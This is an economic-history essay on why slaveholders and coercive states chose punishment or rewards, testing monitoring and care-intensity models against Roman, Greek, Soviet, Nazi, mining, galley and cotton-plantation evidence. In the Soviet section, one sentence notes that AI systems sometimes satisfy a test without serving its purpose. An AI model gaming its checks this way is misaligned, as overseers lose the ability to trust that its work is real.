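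The model can also explain why the same slave might face both punishment and reward. An absent owner would struggle to judge his steward's decisions about planting, but he would notice if the steward ran away. Roman owners branded some runaways and thieves on the forehead. They could threaten a steward with branding while also paying him for a good harvest.

Fenoaltea can explain damage that better information would not prevent. In Dari-Mattiacci's model, an owner with perfect information gets good work from threats and never has to carry them out. Fenoaltea would expect a slave who is too nervous to concentrate to do the job badly even if the owner had perfect information. The frightened machinists at the Watertown Arsenal may be an example, since a misread drawing leads to errors in the finished part that anyone can find with a gauge. Fenoaltea can also explain why an owner might avoid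 whipping slaves for slow digging if he needed their good will for pruning later. Dari-Mattiacci's model can't explain this because the slave in it makes only one decision, about one job, and bears no grudges.

We can add Fenoaltea's psychology to the information model by counting spoiled work as a cost of punishment. Resentment after a flogging raises *k*, because it follows from carrying out the threat. If it doubled *k* from 3 to 6, the owner would need a signal quality above 0.86, instead of 0.75, before punishment became cheaper than rewards. Anxiety begins with the threat itself, so it spoils work even if the owner never punishes anyone. If it spoils work worth half a unit while *k* stays at 3, the required signal quality rises to about 0.83. If it spoils work worth a whole unit or more, rewards are better even when the owner sees everything.

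### How better information moves the limit

In the 2011 paper, Dari-Mattiacci concluded that there is a natural limit to exploiting people through punishment, but that the limit is "mobile and depends on the monitoring technology". Better monitoring may therefore make coercion profitable for owners in a job where it isn't today, even if the work itself doesn't change.

An owner whose *q* is only 0.7 rewards his pruner, because rewards have an expected cost of 1.75 and punishment 2.25. If he finds a way of inspecting the vines that raises *q* to 0.8, the cost of rewards falls to 1.33 and the cost of punishment to 1.00. He will inspect and switch to punishment if the inspections cost less than the 0.75 he saves by switching from his original rewards. The pruner used to receive an expected 1.75 units for 1 unit of effort. He now gets nothing for the same work and bears an expected 0.33 units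 of undeserved punishment.

Fenoaltea's theory gives less reason to expect this switch, since the vines still need as much care and closer inspection might make the pruner more anxious. Cases in which owners learned to check careful work would therefore be a good test of the two theories. It would support Fenoaltea if owners kept offering rewards even though inspection was easy, and Dari-Mattiacci if they turned to threats and the work did not suffer.

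Dari-Mattiacci instead tested his model against the broad history of Roman slavery. From the third century BC, Rome conquered cities full of educated people and enslaved many of them. Rich Romans were also acquiring more estates and businesses than they could manage in person. They gave slaves jobs that were hard to judge from a distance, which he argues led to the spread of rewards. When trade and conquest declined in the second and third centuries AD, owners had fewer educated captives and less need to delegate, and they went back to forcing slaves to do simple farm work.

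The timing fits, but slave prices complicate this explanation. A large supply of captives tends to make slaves cheaper, which lowers *k* and makes punishment more attractive. Scheidel (2005), in *Real Slave Prices and the Relative Cost of Slave Labor*, judged that slaves in Republican Italy were probably fairly cheap, though he called their prices very poorly known. Conquest could therefore have encouraged rewards for educated slaves and harsher treatment for other slaves. The brutal conditions on the large estates, whose slaves joined the revolts of 140 to 70 BC, are consistent with that.

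### The price of watching and the price of slaves

In Dari-Mattiacci's model, the owner gets information about the work at no cost, but in practice someone has to count the baskets and walk the rows. Guthmann and Scheidel's 2025 paper, "The Economics of Greco-Roman Slavery" (*Explorations in Economic History*), builds its model around the cost of this monitoring. In that model, a shortage of free overseers explains why a slave cost only 150 to 200 days' wages in Athens but about 1,000 in Roman Egypt.

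In the model, the owner chooses how much of a slave's output to take. Taking more gives the slave less reason to work, so the owner has to spend more on watching him. Athenian owners also had fewer potential overseers, because military service took citizens away.

Slaves were cheaper in Athens than in Egypt, but their expected return was higher. Guthmann puts it at 12 to 16 percent a year in Athens and about 10 percent in Egypt. At the prices paid, those rates imply that an Athenian owner cleared only about 18 to 32 days' wages a year from each slave, compared with roughly 100 in Egypt. The Athenian could accept the smaller surplus because he had paid so little for the slave.

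These figures don't let us predict whether Athenian or Egyptian owners should have used the whip more, because they point to two opposing effects of unknown size. Watching slaves cost more in Athens, and scarce overseers make mistaken punishment more likely, which favors rewards. But slaves were also cheaper there, so a mistaken punishment cost the owner less. If a flogging destroyed a tenth of a slave's value, it would cost an Athenian owner 15 to 20 days' wages and an Egyptian owner about 100.

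The prices don't prove that supervision caused the difference, either. Owners who have already put slaves into the jobs where they are most useful will pay less for another slave, even if overseers are plentiful. To separate these explanations, historians would need evidence of what owners spent on overseers, or of how slave prices changed when free overseers became scarce.

Owners also had to guard against escape and revolt, which is a different problem from judging work. *Choice of slavery institutions in Ancient Greece* (2023) compares the slaves of Athens with the helots of Sparta, who farmed their native land and were treated harshly. It combines Fenoaltea's distinction between effort and care with the cost of guarding slaves and the risk that they would escape or rebel. A Spartan might have known how much grain each helot harvested and still have feared an uprising. The harsh treatment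 of the helots is therefore weak evidence that their work was easy to observe or needed little care.

Other economists have focused on the alternatives workers had if they refused to work. Chwe (1990), in *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, argued that employers inflict pain on workers with bad alternatives, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, modeled employers who could spend money to make those alternatives worse. Dari-Mattiacci held the alternatives fixed in his model to isolate the effect of information.

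*Slavery versus Labor* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Oliveira, 2021) identifies two advantages of buying a slave over hiring a free worker. Physical punishment makes it cheaper to enforce work, and a slave cannot leave at will, which saves the cost of replacing him. The second advantage does not depend on punishment. A merchant who had to reward his agent to get good service might still prefer to own him, because a free man could take his knowledge of the business to a competitor.

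## Jobs in which only part of the work is measured

The slave in Dari-Mattiacci's model makes one decision, whether to work. Most jobs involve several decisions, and an owner may be able to check some easily and others not at all. Suppose he counts the vines each pruner finishes in a day but cannot judge the cuts. If he flogs anyone who finishes fewer than a hundred, the pruners will probably finish a hundred, and the easiest way to do so is to look less closely at each vine.

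Economists call the neglect of the unmeasured part of a job the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom developed the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples was a dispute over paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect curiosity and writing to drill students for the test. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went beyond drilling and gave her classes answers to the test.

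### How a strong incentive can ruin the work

Let *t1* be the attention a pruner gives to speed, which the owner can measure, and *t2* the attention he gives to the quality of his cuts, which the owner can't. The model has two important assumptions. One is that the pruner cares only about how much attention he gives in total, so anything he spends on speed leaves him less willing to spend more on quality. The other is that he doesn't dislike all work. Up to a point he would rather be busy than idle, and he gives that much effort willingly. If he willingly gives 2 units, we can write the cost of the work to him as

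cost = (*t1* + *t2* − 2)²/2

The burden on the worker is zero when he gives exactly 2 units of effort. It rises if he gives less, because he gets bored, or more, because he gets tired. Suppose also that output is *t1* × *t2*, so work is worthless if it is fast but done without any care, or careful but never finished.

With no incentive, the pruner gives 2 units and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he does what the owner asks. The best division is 1 and 1, which gives an output of 1.

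Now the owner offers a reward of 1 for each unit of *t1*. The pruner stops attending to quality, because it tires him and earns him nothing. He works faster until the added fatigue from another unit would cancel out the reward, which happens at *t1* = 3. His total effort is 50% higher than before, but output is 3 × 0, or zero. Even a reward of 0.1 per unit would reduce output to zero, because he would give 2.1 units to speed and none to quality.

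If the owner could measure both parts and paid 1 for each unit of either, the pruner would again give 3 units, but he would be willing to divide them equally. Output would then be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, so the strong incentive does harm only because it covers half the job.

Holmstrom and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why contracts for remodeling a house rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are a great nuisance. A builder who hurried to earn the bonus would skimp on details that the homeowner can't easily specify. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers are better at setting and checking quality standards.

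Output falls to zero because the example's assumptions are extreme. In some jobs, attention to one part of the work makes the other easier. A pruner who sharpens his knife to work faster will also make cleaner cuts, so rewarding his speed could improve both.

### What happens to willing effort under coercion

Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing about firms, so applying their model to slaves and prisoners is an inference. The simplest version replaces the reward with a threat. The owner threatens the pruner with 3 units of pain and subtracts one unit for each unit of *t1*. The pruner again chooses 3 units of speed and no care. He escapes punishment, and the owner gets the full number of vines pruned, but they are ruined.

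Even a calm slave with no resentment would do the same, because taking care does not protect him from punishment. This result is distinct from the problem of signal quality, since it can occur even when the owner's count is completely accurate.

A fixed quota does less damage than a threat that keeps pushing for more, because the slave gains nothing by exceeding the quota. If the owner demands 1 unit of speed, the pruner still has 1 unit of willing effort left for the cuts, and output stays at 1. If the owner demands 1.5, only 0.5 is left and output falls to 0.75, while a quota of 2 leaves no effort for care.

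A worker under threat can therefore still work carefully, provided he has willing effort to spare. But coercion probably reduces willing effort, because someone who is held captive and beaten has little reason to do more than he must. The table shows the best result an owner can get from a quota for speed alone as willing effort falls.

| Willing effort | Best quota for speed | Effort left for care | Output |
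|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | Any | 0 | 0 |

If willing effort falls by half, the owner loses three-quarters of his output. An employer of free workers can often avoid this loss by paying a fixed wage, keeping bonuses small and relying on people to do a decent job. An owner who has destroyed that willingness has to measure every important part of the work, pay for good will, or accept poor quality.

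If the owner can measure both speed and care, he can enforce 1 unit of each and get an output of 1 even from a slave who makes no willing effort. But the same work, which was no hardship for the willing pruner, causes the slave 2 units of hardship, so the threat has to be at least that severe.

Owners can also remove whatever competes with the work for a slave's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that employers rely more on rules, such as bans on personal phone calls, when they can't measure performance well. A slaveholder can go much further by locking people up or forbidding them to keep gardens. Such restrictions may keep a slave at the vine, but he will examine it carefully only if he prefers that to doing nothing.

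Coercion doesn't always destroy willing effort. In *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich*, Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who had laid bricks in a Soviet labor camp, describes a prisoner so absorbed in building a wall that he keeps going after the signal to stop. A novel is weak evidence of how common this was, but this one plausibly portrays a man who cares about his work and hates the people he does it for. The argument holds only if coercion reduces willing effort on average, and the size of that reduction matters a great deal.

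### Large rewards cause the same problem

A field experiment in five Chinese factories found that bonuses can also damage quality. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) studied 126 workers who made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. At times, the workers could earn a bonus of about 40 percent of their base pay for producing more. The factories checked quality only lightly and did not trace faults to individuals, but the researchers hired inspectors who secretly traced them. The bonus raised productivity by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent.

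On those averages, the increase in defects would have reduced the number of good items made per hour only if about one item in six had been defective to begin with. Whether the bonus was worthwhile would depend on how much harm each faulty item did, since a bad clock is a nuisance but a bad cut may spoil a vine for years.

The effect was much larger among workers on a flat hourly wage, whose productivity rose by 29 percent and whose defect rate nearly doubled. Among workers who already earned piece rates, productivity rose by only 3.7 percent, with no statistically significant change in defects. These workers had probably been working close to their limit. Many earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality, but Hong and colleagues point out that in most of those studies the workers knew their employers could see the quality of their work.

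The experiment also suggests that employers can increase willing effort cheaply. An encouraging letter with no money attached raised productivity by 9 percent, more than half the effect of the bonus.

Careless work under threat does not by itself show that pain makes workers careless, because an equally strong reward for the same measured result might do so too. For example, if an owner promised freedom to the slave whose vines bore the most grapes, the winner might have left too many buds on them, which can produce a heavy crop but weaken the vines.

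In the Congo, the Abir company used flogging and hostage-taking to make villagers collect wild rubber. According to *The end of red rubber* (Harms, 1975), the company's system for constantly increasing production exhausted the supply and had broken down by 1906. Rubber also ran short, for different reasons, in parts of Africa that were open to free trade, so coercion was not the only cause of shortages.

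One solution is to give the worker a stake in whatever he might otherwise neglect. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of any extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus. The franchisee can safely have the stronger incentive because he also loses if the restaurant's reputation suffers. A tenant with a long lease on a vineyard is in a similar position. However, this solution is an ordinary reward and would be hard to reproduce with threats.

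### Soviet weapons and the punishment of bad work

Under Stalin, the Soviet state set output plans for its weapons factories in rubles, with fixed prices and quality standards. *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) uses formerly secret files to show how managers met these plans by cutting quality where buyers were unlikely to notice. In 1934 the managers of one aircraft factory received a reprimand for poor work and, three days later, bonuses for fulfilling the previous year's plan.

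These managers were not forced laborers, and they responded to bonuses as well as threats. The evidence also comes from disputes over deliveries, which emphasize faults, while Soviet weapons earned a good reputation in battle. The case is useful mainly because the government tried so many ways to protect quality, including severe punishment.

In *Poor Work Declared a Crime* (1929), the Central Executive Committee and the Council of People's Commissars of the USSR complained that quality was falling as output grew. Their decree set a penalty of up to five years in prison for the systematic or mass production of inferior goods. The government strengthened the law in 1933, but by 1939 it was no longer enforced. Buyers had few other suppliers and could not risk offending the ones they had. In *Economic Crime and Punishment*, Belova describes low-quality production as typically a "victimless"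 crime, because neither side wanted to report it.

Punishing defects works better when someone notices them quickly and can trace them to the person responsible. Hong and colleagues cite a study of American windshield installers who earned piece rates but had to replace faulty windshields at their own expense. A customer with a leaking windshield will complain, and the company can find out who fitted it.

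Soviet factories also had their own inspectors, but these worked for the directors, who wanted to meet the output plan. One chief inspector refused to pass defective goods without written orders and lost his job two months later. The army therefore stationed its own agents in the factories, and the defense ministry paid them. By 1940 these agents and their staff numbered 20,281. At one munitions plant that year, the factory's inspectors scrapped 2.74 percent of shell cases, and the army's agent then scrapped another 10.5 percent.

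Independent inspection caught faults that the factories had let through, but it was expensive and incomplete. The inspectors also had to keep the army supplied, so they often let factories count next month's production toward this month's plan. During the war they accepted many tanks with known defects. At one tank factory, recently assembled from evacuated plants, only 7 percent of the tanks they accepted in 1942 were free of defects.

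Adding more targets did not solve the problem. Soviet plans also covered costs, investment and deliveries, and Belova found that managers who couldn't meet every target had to choose which ones to miss. Workers can also fake whatever an overseer measures, much as AI systems sometimes satisfy a test without serving its purpose. Prisoners in Soviet labor camps became good at faking their results, a practice they called *tukhta*. Welsh interprets it as resistance that developed in response to the camps' auditing methods.

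### Dividing the job into measurable steps

An owner who can measure only part of a job may be able to split it between workers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. A vineyard owner could threaten the men who dig and reward the men who prune. This would help even if slaves never held the grudges that worried Fenoaltea, because a pruner with no digging quota has no reason to rush his cuts.

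Masters can also break skilled work into steps simple enough to supervise, as planters did with gang labor. *Fordism and Unfree Labour* (Hachtmann 2010) describes how German arms manufacturers in the Second World War divided complex jobs into a few repetitive movements so that concentration camp prisoners could do them after brief training. By early 1944, about 36,000 prisoners were working in the aircraft industry.

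In 1943, William Werner, an expert on aircraft engines, told Hermann Göring why assembly lines were appealing. He expected unauthorized breaks and absences to increase as factories used more foreigners. On a complete assembly line, all work would stop if one person left, and managers could easily find the "culprit".

Many of the companies used rewards as well as terror. They gave productive prisoners certificates to exchange for cigarettes and extra food in the camp canteen. But the camps were starving these people, so the extra food was hardly an ordinary reward.

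Historians disagree about how productive this system was. Karl-Heinz Roth argued that companies could use slave labor profitably with the most modern technology, while Wolfgang Sofsky thought the work served mainly as a means of terror. Hachtmann considers both positions exaggerated and judges that prisoners were economically useful to the companies from about 1942. Their usefulness doesn't show that they worked as well as free employees, because the companies turned to them when other labor was scarce.

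Werner's argument was also about lost time rather than quality. A manager can tell from a stopped line that someone has left his place, but not that a rivet was badly set and may work loose months later. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that owners can't always separate output from quality. The person setting the rivet can still save time by taking less care, however finely a manager divides the work.

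## Mines, galleys and plantations

Miners, galley slaves and cotton hands did some of the heaviest forced labor in history, so the care-intensity thesis should explain their treatment best. Masters did use a great deal of violence in these industries. But heavy work also tends to be easy to watch, so Dari-Mattiacci's model predicts the violence too. The most useful evidence comes from less typical jobs, where the work was heavy but hard to judge, or took care but was easy to check.

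### Mines

Slaves dug most of the silver ore at Laurion, near Athens. In *Ways and Means*, Xenophon reports that the politician Nicias hired out a thousand of them to a Thracian named Sosias. Sosias paid an obol a day for each man, about a sixth of a laborer's wage, and had to keep the number of men constant, so he bore the cost of replacing anyone he worked to death. Good supervisors were evidently scarce. In another book, Xenophon repeats a story that Nicias paid 6,000 drachmas for a man to manage his mines, thirty or forty times the price of an ordinary slave.

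Some of the work at Laurion required care. After crushing the ore, workers washed it to separate the heavy, silver-bearing grains from the waste, and a careless washer could let silver run off with the water. We don't know whether owners treated washers better than diggers. Some miners took pride in their skill. On his tombstone, Atotas, a miner from the Black Sea coast, boasts that nobody could match him at his craft, though he may have been free by the time he died.

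Fenoaltea cited two Greek writers, Diodorus and Strabo, on the misery of Roman mines. Diodorus describes overseers in Spain beating slaves to keep them working until many died. Strabo describes an arsenic mine in northern Anatolia whose contractors bought slaves sold by their owners for committing crimes. The air was so poisonous, and so many miners died, that the mine was often left idle as unprofitable. The work was heavy, but these men were probably also cheap. In Dari-Mattiacci's terms, their low price reduced the relative cost of punishment, which would favor the whip in any job. The companies that later leased convicts for American coal mines had a similar incentive.

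Potosí, a silver mine in what is now Bolivia, allows a better comparison because forced and free men both worked there. Under a labor draft called the *mita*, the Spanish crown made Andean communities send men to the mine in rotation. Fenoaltea, using Enrique Tandeter's research on the late colonial period, noted that the forced workers carried and ground ore, while the skilled pick-men who cut the ore from the seam were all free.

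Effort alone does not explain this division, since cutting rock by hand is exhausting. A pick-man also needed skill, which draftees had little time to learn before they went home. His work was harder to judge, too, because an overseer could count a carrier's loads, but a pick-man worked in the dark at the end of a tunnel, and low output might only mean poor rock. Potosí therefore fits the observation theory at least as well as Fenoaltea's. In another note, Fenoaltea also suggested a simpler explanation, listing ore grinding at Potosí among the jobs so unpleasant that they fell to unfree workers.

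Masters freed more slaves in mines where workers washed gold out of gravel, such as those in the Chocó. The goldfields of Minas Gerais in Brazil were similar. Many owners there let slaves prospect on their own in return for a fixed weekly payment, and a slave who found more than he owed could save toward his freedom. By 1786, free people of African descent made up roughly a third of the region's population, though many of them had been born free. Washing gold takes care, as Fenoaltea argued. But a fixed payment also suits an owner who can't tell how much gold a slave has found, regardless of how carefully the slave works.

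Brazil's diamond washings used rewards as well as close supervision. The English mineralogist John Mawe described them in *Travels in the Interior of Brazil* (1812). Slaves raked gravel in troughs of running water while overseers watched from high seats. A slave who found a diamond clapped his hands and held it up. If it weighed at least 17½ carats, the administration bought his freedom from his owner. It gave him new clothes or other presents for smaller stones. The overseers moved slaves from trough to trough to keep them from retrieving stones they had hidden in the gravel.

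An overseer on one of those seats could easily see whether a slave was raking, but could easily miss a diamond the slave had palmed. The administration used its biggest reward for what its overseers were likely to miss, as Dari-Mattiacci's model would predict. Fenoaltea's model can also explain the reward, because a resentful slave might let a diamond wash away, but the precautions Mawe described were mostly against theft.

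### Galleys

A galley rower chained to a bench repeats the same stroke for hours, and an overseer walking between the benches can see who is slackening. How much skill the rower needs depends on how the shipbuilder has arranged the oars.

In the older rowing arrangement on sixteenth-century Mediterranean galleys, each man pulled his own oar, usually with three men to a bench. In the newer one, four or more men shared a single large oar, so one experienced rower could guide the stroke while the others supplied the force. Fenoaltea, citing John Guilmartin's *Gunpowder and Galleys* (1974), noted that the older arrangement was technically superior but needed skilled oarsmen. Navies moved to shared oars as they came to depend more on convicts and slaves.

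Navies mostly used forced labor on shared oars, even though effort is easier to check on separate ones. When each man has his own oar, an overseer can see whose stroke is late. When five men share an oar, one of them can let the others do the pulling, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. A theory based only on how easily effort can be observed would therefore wrongly predict that navies preferred forced labor for separate oars.

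The galleys are therefore some of the best evidence that the work itself can limit coercion, even when bad work is easy to see. But they are better evidence about skill than about care. A convict with his own oar may have rowed badly because he was untrained, in which case good treatment wouldn't have helped much either.

Guilmartin's other considerations, as Fenoaltea lists them, were whether the fleet was permanent, how long it spent at sea each year, and whether the rowers also had to fight. A navy could send free rowers home in the autumn, but it had to feed its slaves all winter. Free rowers could also fight when the ships closed with the enemy, whereas captains would not want to arm slaves they had chained and beaten.

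Commanders who needed their rowers to fight offered them freedom. Before the battle of Lepanto in 1571, Don John of Austria promised it to the Christian convicts in his fleet if they fought well. In 406 BC the Athenians, short of crews, had similarly freed the slaves who rowed for them at Arginusae. Each man on their warships pulled his own oar, which took skill, so the case fits the idea that skilled rowing calls for rewards. But it was also an emergency, in which a mutiny could have lost the war.

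### How a field gang worked

On a large cotton plantation in the American South, the overseer sent most of the hands into the fields in gangs, typically one with hoes and another with plows. A driver, often a slave himself, kept each gang working at one pace until evening. The main alternative was the task system, in which each slave had a set amount of work and could stop when he finished it.

Olmsted watched nearly 200 slaves hoeing in parallel lines across a field in the Mississippi Valley. They did not look up or slow down even when he and others rode past at speed. A driver was threatening them with a whip, but Olmsted did not see him hit anyone. When people work in a line, anyone who slows down soon falls behind the rest, so the driver could easily tell who was slowing down. The threat alone may therefore have been enough to keep them working, as in Dari-Mattiacci's model.

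In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that gangs made plantations unusually productive. They described planting as a procession in which plowmen ridged the soil, harrowers broke up the clods, drillers made holes, and other workers dropped in the seed and covered it. Later in the season, a hoe gang thinned and weeded the cotton with a plow gang behind it, so each gang pressed the other to keep up. The drivers also inspected the quality of the work, which mattered because a hoe can cut down a young cotton plant as easily as a weed.

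Fogel and Engerman measured total factor productivity, the output a farm gets from a given combination of land, labor and capital. They concluded that Southern slave agriculture was 35 percent more efficient than Northern family farming in 1860. Fogel later estimated that slaves who worked in gangs were over 70 percent more productive than free farmers or slaves on small farms. He thought these slaves worked so intensely that they produced as much in about 35 minutes as a free farmer did in an hour.

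One criticism concerns how Fogel and Engerman counted workers. They counted each of the many women and children in plantation fields as only part of a man, which lowers the measured amount of labor and makes plantations look more productive. When Gavin Wright recalculated the figures counting everyone equally, he found that only middle-sized plantations in the Southwest would have had any advantage.

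The published version of *Were Antebellum Cotton Plantations Factories in the Field?*, by the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, includes averages that show how much the choice matters. The table converts these averages into output per worker, with free farms in the cotton South set at 100.

| Type of farm in 1860 | Everyone counted equally | Weighted by age and sex |
|---|---|---|
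| Free, cotton South | 100 | 100 |
| Northern | 82 | 99 |
| 1 to 15 slaves | 97 | 109 |
| 16 to 49 slaves | 113 | 130 |
| 50 or more slaves | 118 | 135 |

The largest plantations do better than free farms in both columns, but the weights almost double their lead. The figures are not adjusted for better land or longer hours. They show that large slaveholders got more out of each worker in a year, but not whether they got more out of each hour of work.

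Another criticism is that the gangs did not work as Fogel and Engerman described. Olmstead and Rhode (2013), in *Were Antebellum Cotton Plantations Factories in the Field?*, checked the diary of Francis Terry Leak, a Mississippi planter whom earlier writers had used as a model of gang labor. They could locate both his hoe hands and his plow hands on 40 days in the summer of 1853, and on 26 of those days the two groups never entered the same field. Eli Capell, another planter in the gang literature, almost always used tasks.

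There was also little gang work in winter, and none during the harvest, when slaves picked individually. If gangs worked for six months of the year, their members would have had to be 140 percent more productive than free farmers in those months to be 70 percent more productive over the whole year. Olmstead and Rhode thought truly interdependent gang work might have taken only a few weeks. They allowed that gangs may have made supervision easier, which matters more for the care-intensity thesis. A driver could make a line of hoers work faster whether or not a plow gang was following close behind.

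Emancipation allows a rough comparison of the same people's labor under slavery and in freedom. In *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that freed people supplied 28 to 37 percent less labor per head than they had as slaves. Planters tried to keep the gangs going for wages, but the freed people resisted, and many became sharecroppers on family plots. Much of the fall in labor came from shorter hours and from women and children leaving the fields. The fall is strong evidence that slavery extracted more labor than planters could have hired at wages they were willing to pay, but weaker evidence that slaves worked harder in each hour.

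### What a bad worker could damage

A slave could destroy several years of growth by ruining a vine, but only part of one year's crop by cutting down a row of cotton. Fenoaltea used this difference to explain why Roman vine and olive estates might have been gentler than cotton plantations, and he estimated how much property a worker could damage on each.

American slaves in 1860 worked with about $600 of assets each. Most of that was land, which is hard to damage, so the analysis includes only the assets that a careless or angry slave could spoil.

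| Asset | Share of the $600 | Share open to damage |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock and equipment | 18% | 18% |
| Buildings | 14% | 14% |
| Improvements to land | 38% | 4% |
| Unimproved land | 30% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 36% |

The improvements contribute little because about nine-tenths of their value came from clearing the land and digging ditches, which a slave could hardly undo. The total is about $200, a quarter of the price of an average slave and an eighth of the price of a prime field hand.

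In a Roman vineyard, the improvements cost about 2,000 sesterces per iugerum. An ordinary farm slave also cost about 2,000 sesterces and could tend five iugera, so he looked after improvements worth 10,000 sesterces, five times his own price. The figures for the American South are averages that include children and old people, so Fenoaltea allowed each Roman worker up to four dependents. Even with four, the improvements were worth about as much as the slaves, compared with a quarter as much in the South. He left out the buildings, animals and tools, which would have raised the Roman figure further.

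An owner with this much at stake had more to lose from a slave's ill will. Fenoaltea cited Columella as evidence that owners took this risk into account. Columella disapproved of farming with chain gangs and debt prisoners, wanted overseers who could manage men without cruelty, and would even let slaves stay in the infirmary when they were only pretending to be ill. But he was giving advice, which many owners may have ignored.

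The elder Cato, writing about two centuries earlier, described much harsher management of the same crops. In his handbook, which deals largely with vineyards and olive groves, he advises the owner to sell old and sickly slaves. He also set a bread ration for slaves in fetters and raised it when they began digging the vines. Digging is the heaviest part of vineyard work, so Fenoaltea could reply that Cato's chained men were not the ones who pruned. But a resentful man digging among the vines with a mattock could do a great deal of harm, and Cato kept the diggers in fetters despite that risk.

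The surviving evidence from Rome and the American South also differs. Former American slaves left memoirs and interviews, and Fenoaltea counted 125 page references to brutality and whipping in the index of one collection. No Roman vineyard slave left anything comparable. If we knew the South only from planters' advice to one another, it would look gentler too. Thomas Affleck, for example, who sold account books to cotton planters, warned overseers never to punish slaves in anger.

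If Roman slaveholders really were milder, the value of the vines that slaves could damage is only one possible reason. Bad pruning was also harder to detect than light cotton picking, a trained vinedresser was expensive to injure, and freedom was a more attractive reward in Rome than in the American South.

Olives might help to separate these explanations. Columella thought they needed much less attention than vines and could survive years of neglect. An olive tree therefore needs little daily care, but it takes a long time to replace if someone cuts it down. If owners treated slaves in olive groves as mildly as they treated vinedressers, fear of sabotage would explain the mild treatment better than the difficulty of the work. The Roman writers usually discuss the two crops together, so this is hard to check.

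### Athens and Sparta

In *Choice of slavery institutions in Ancient Greece*, the economist George Tridimas attributes part of the difference between Athenian slaves and Spartan helots to soil fertility. In his model, fertility affects how much farm output depends on effort versus care, and therefore whether a profit-seeking owner is harsh or kind. The Athenians used slaves in everything from mines to banks, and often allowed them some freedoms and extra pay.

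The helots fit the effort explanation badly. Most farmed without a Spartan standing over them, handed over part of the harvest, and kept the rest. A helot who grew more grain could therefore eat better, which is an ordinary reward. The Spartans' violence, which included secret killings of helots, served mainly to prevent rebellion.

Comparisons within Athens are more useful. A slave hauling ore at Laurion and a slave clerk in a bank lived under the same laws and were bought in the same markets, so any general mildness in Athenian slavery cannot explain why their lives differed. But the clerk's work both required more care and was harder to judge, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

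### Where slaves worked in 1860

If pain gives owners an advantage mainly in heavy work, we might expect most slaves to do heavy work once new captives stop arriving. *The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) estimates where slaves aged 16 to 50 worked in 1860, half a century after Congress banned slave imports.

| Sector | Enslaved workers | Share |
|---|---|---|
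| Agriculture | 1,600,000 | 83% |
| Manufacturing, including mining | 77,000 | 4% |
| Services | 259,000 | 13% |

Census takers did not record what slaves did, so the study assigned each one to the owner's sector. A blacksmith on a cotton plantation therefore appears under agriculture, and a field hand who belonged to a local lawyer may appear under services. The totals are broadly consistent with the thesis, but farming includes both hoeing and horse-breaking, and the data don't show who worked under threats.

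Allen and colleagues also found other reasons for where slaves were located. Free people tended to avoid malarial counties, and those who lived there tended to avoid farm work. Enslaved workers were more common in those counties and more likely to work on farms there. They were also more common farther from the North, where escape was harder. Owners could send slaves to places that free workers disliked and keep them there, so many would have ended up in the cotton fields even if pain had been no better at producing effort than at producing care.

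The same study used the pay records of US Army forts, where slaves and free people did the same jobs. The army paid 18 percent less for a hired slave than for a free worker in the same occupation at the same fort. Allen and colleagues assume that both were equally productive and that the gap reflects the slave's keep, which the fort provided. If threats spoil careful work, part of the gap may be a discount for lower quality, and that discount should be larger for carpenters than for laborers. Comparing the pay gap across occupations would test the thesis fairly directly.

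### Picking cotton by weight

Cotton picking took up more labor than any other job on most plantations, but it was not especially heavy work. Pickers needed quick fingers and persistence to pull the fiber out of thorny burrs, and careless pickers brought in leaves and dirt with the cotton. Women did it about as well as men. Olmstead and Rhode (2020), in *Slave Productivity in Cotton Picking*, analyzed 755,005 daily records of 7,022 slaves and found that women picked about 2 percent more than men before 1840 and 7 to 11 percent less afterward. These small gaps also support Wright's criticism, since a method that counts a woman's labor as much less than a man's will attribute some of her work to the plantation's efficiency.

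The overseer usually weighed each person's cotton at the end of the day. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, quote a Mississippi doctor, J. W. Monett, who described how the overseer then read down his slate and called out anyone who had brought in less than usual. If the overseer rejected the picker's excuse, he gave ten, twenty or fifty strokes of the whip. Slaves could also be whipped for "trashy" cotton.

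Dari-Mattiacci's model fits this routine well. The work needed dexterity and some care, but the owner could learn most of what he wanted to know by weighing the cotton and looking in the basket. Because the overseer compared the weight of each picker's cotton with that picker's usual amount and listened to his excuse, he was less likely to flog someone who had done his best. Planters also used some rewards. The Hillyer plantation in Georgia kept extensive records of payments to slaves for cotton. But Olmstead and Rhode found picking contests in the plantation books less often than earlier histories had led them to expect.

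Whipping was part of the system, but historians disagree about whether it explains why cotton picking became so much faster. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the average amount picked rose from 28.1 pounds a day in 1801 to 114.2 pounds in 1862. They mainly credit new varieties bred from Mexican seed, whose larger bolls opened wide and made the fiber easier to remove. In *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), the historian Edward Baptist instead attributed the increase to torture, arguing that planters raised a picker's quota each time he met it and whipped him if he fell short.

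A quota that keeps rising gives people a reason to hold back. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out how strong that reason is. Let *b* be the penalty for each pound short of the quota, λ the fraction of any extra output that the master adds to the next quota, and *r* the rate at which the worker discounts the future. The worker will increase his output until

cost of one more pound = *b*/(1 + λ/*r*)

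If the master adds half of any extra output to the next quota and the worker discounts the future by 10 percent a period, the threat has only a sixth of the force it would have with a fixed quota. Masters might avoid this by basing quotas on what they thought a slave could do, but then they would need to know more than the weights of his past output.

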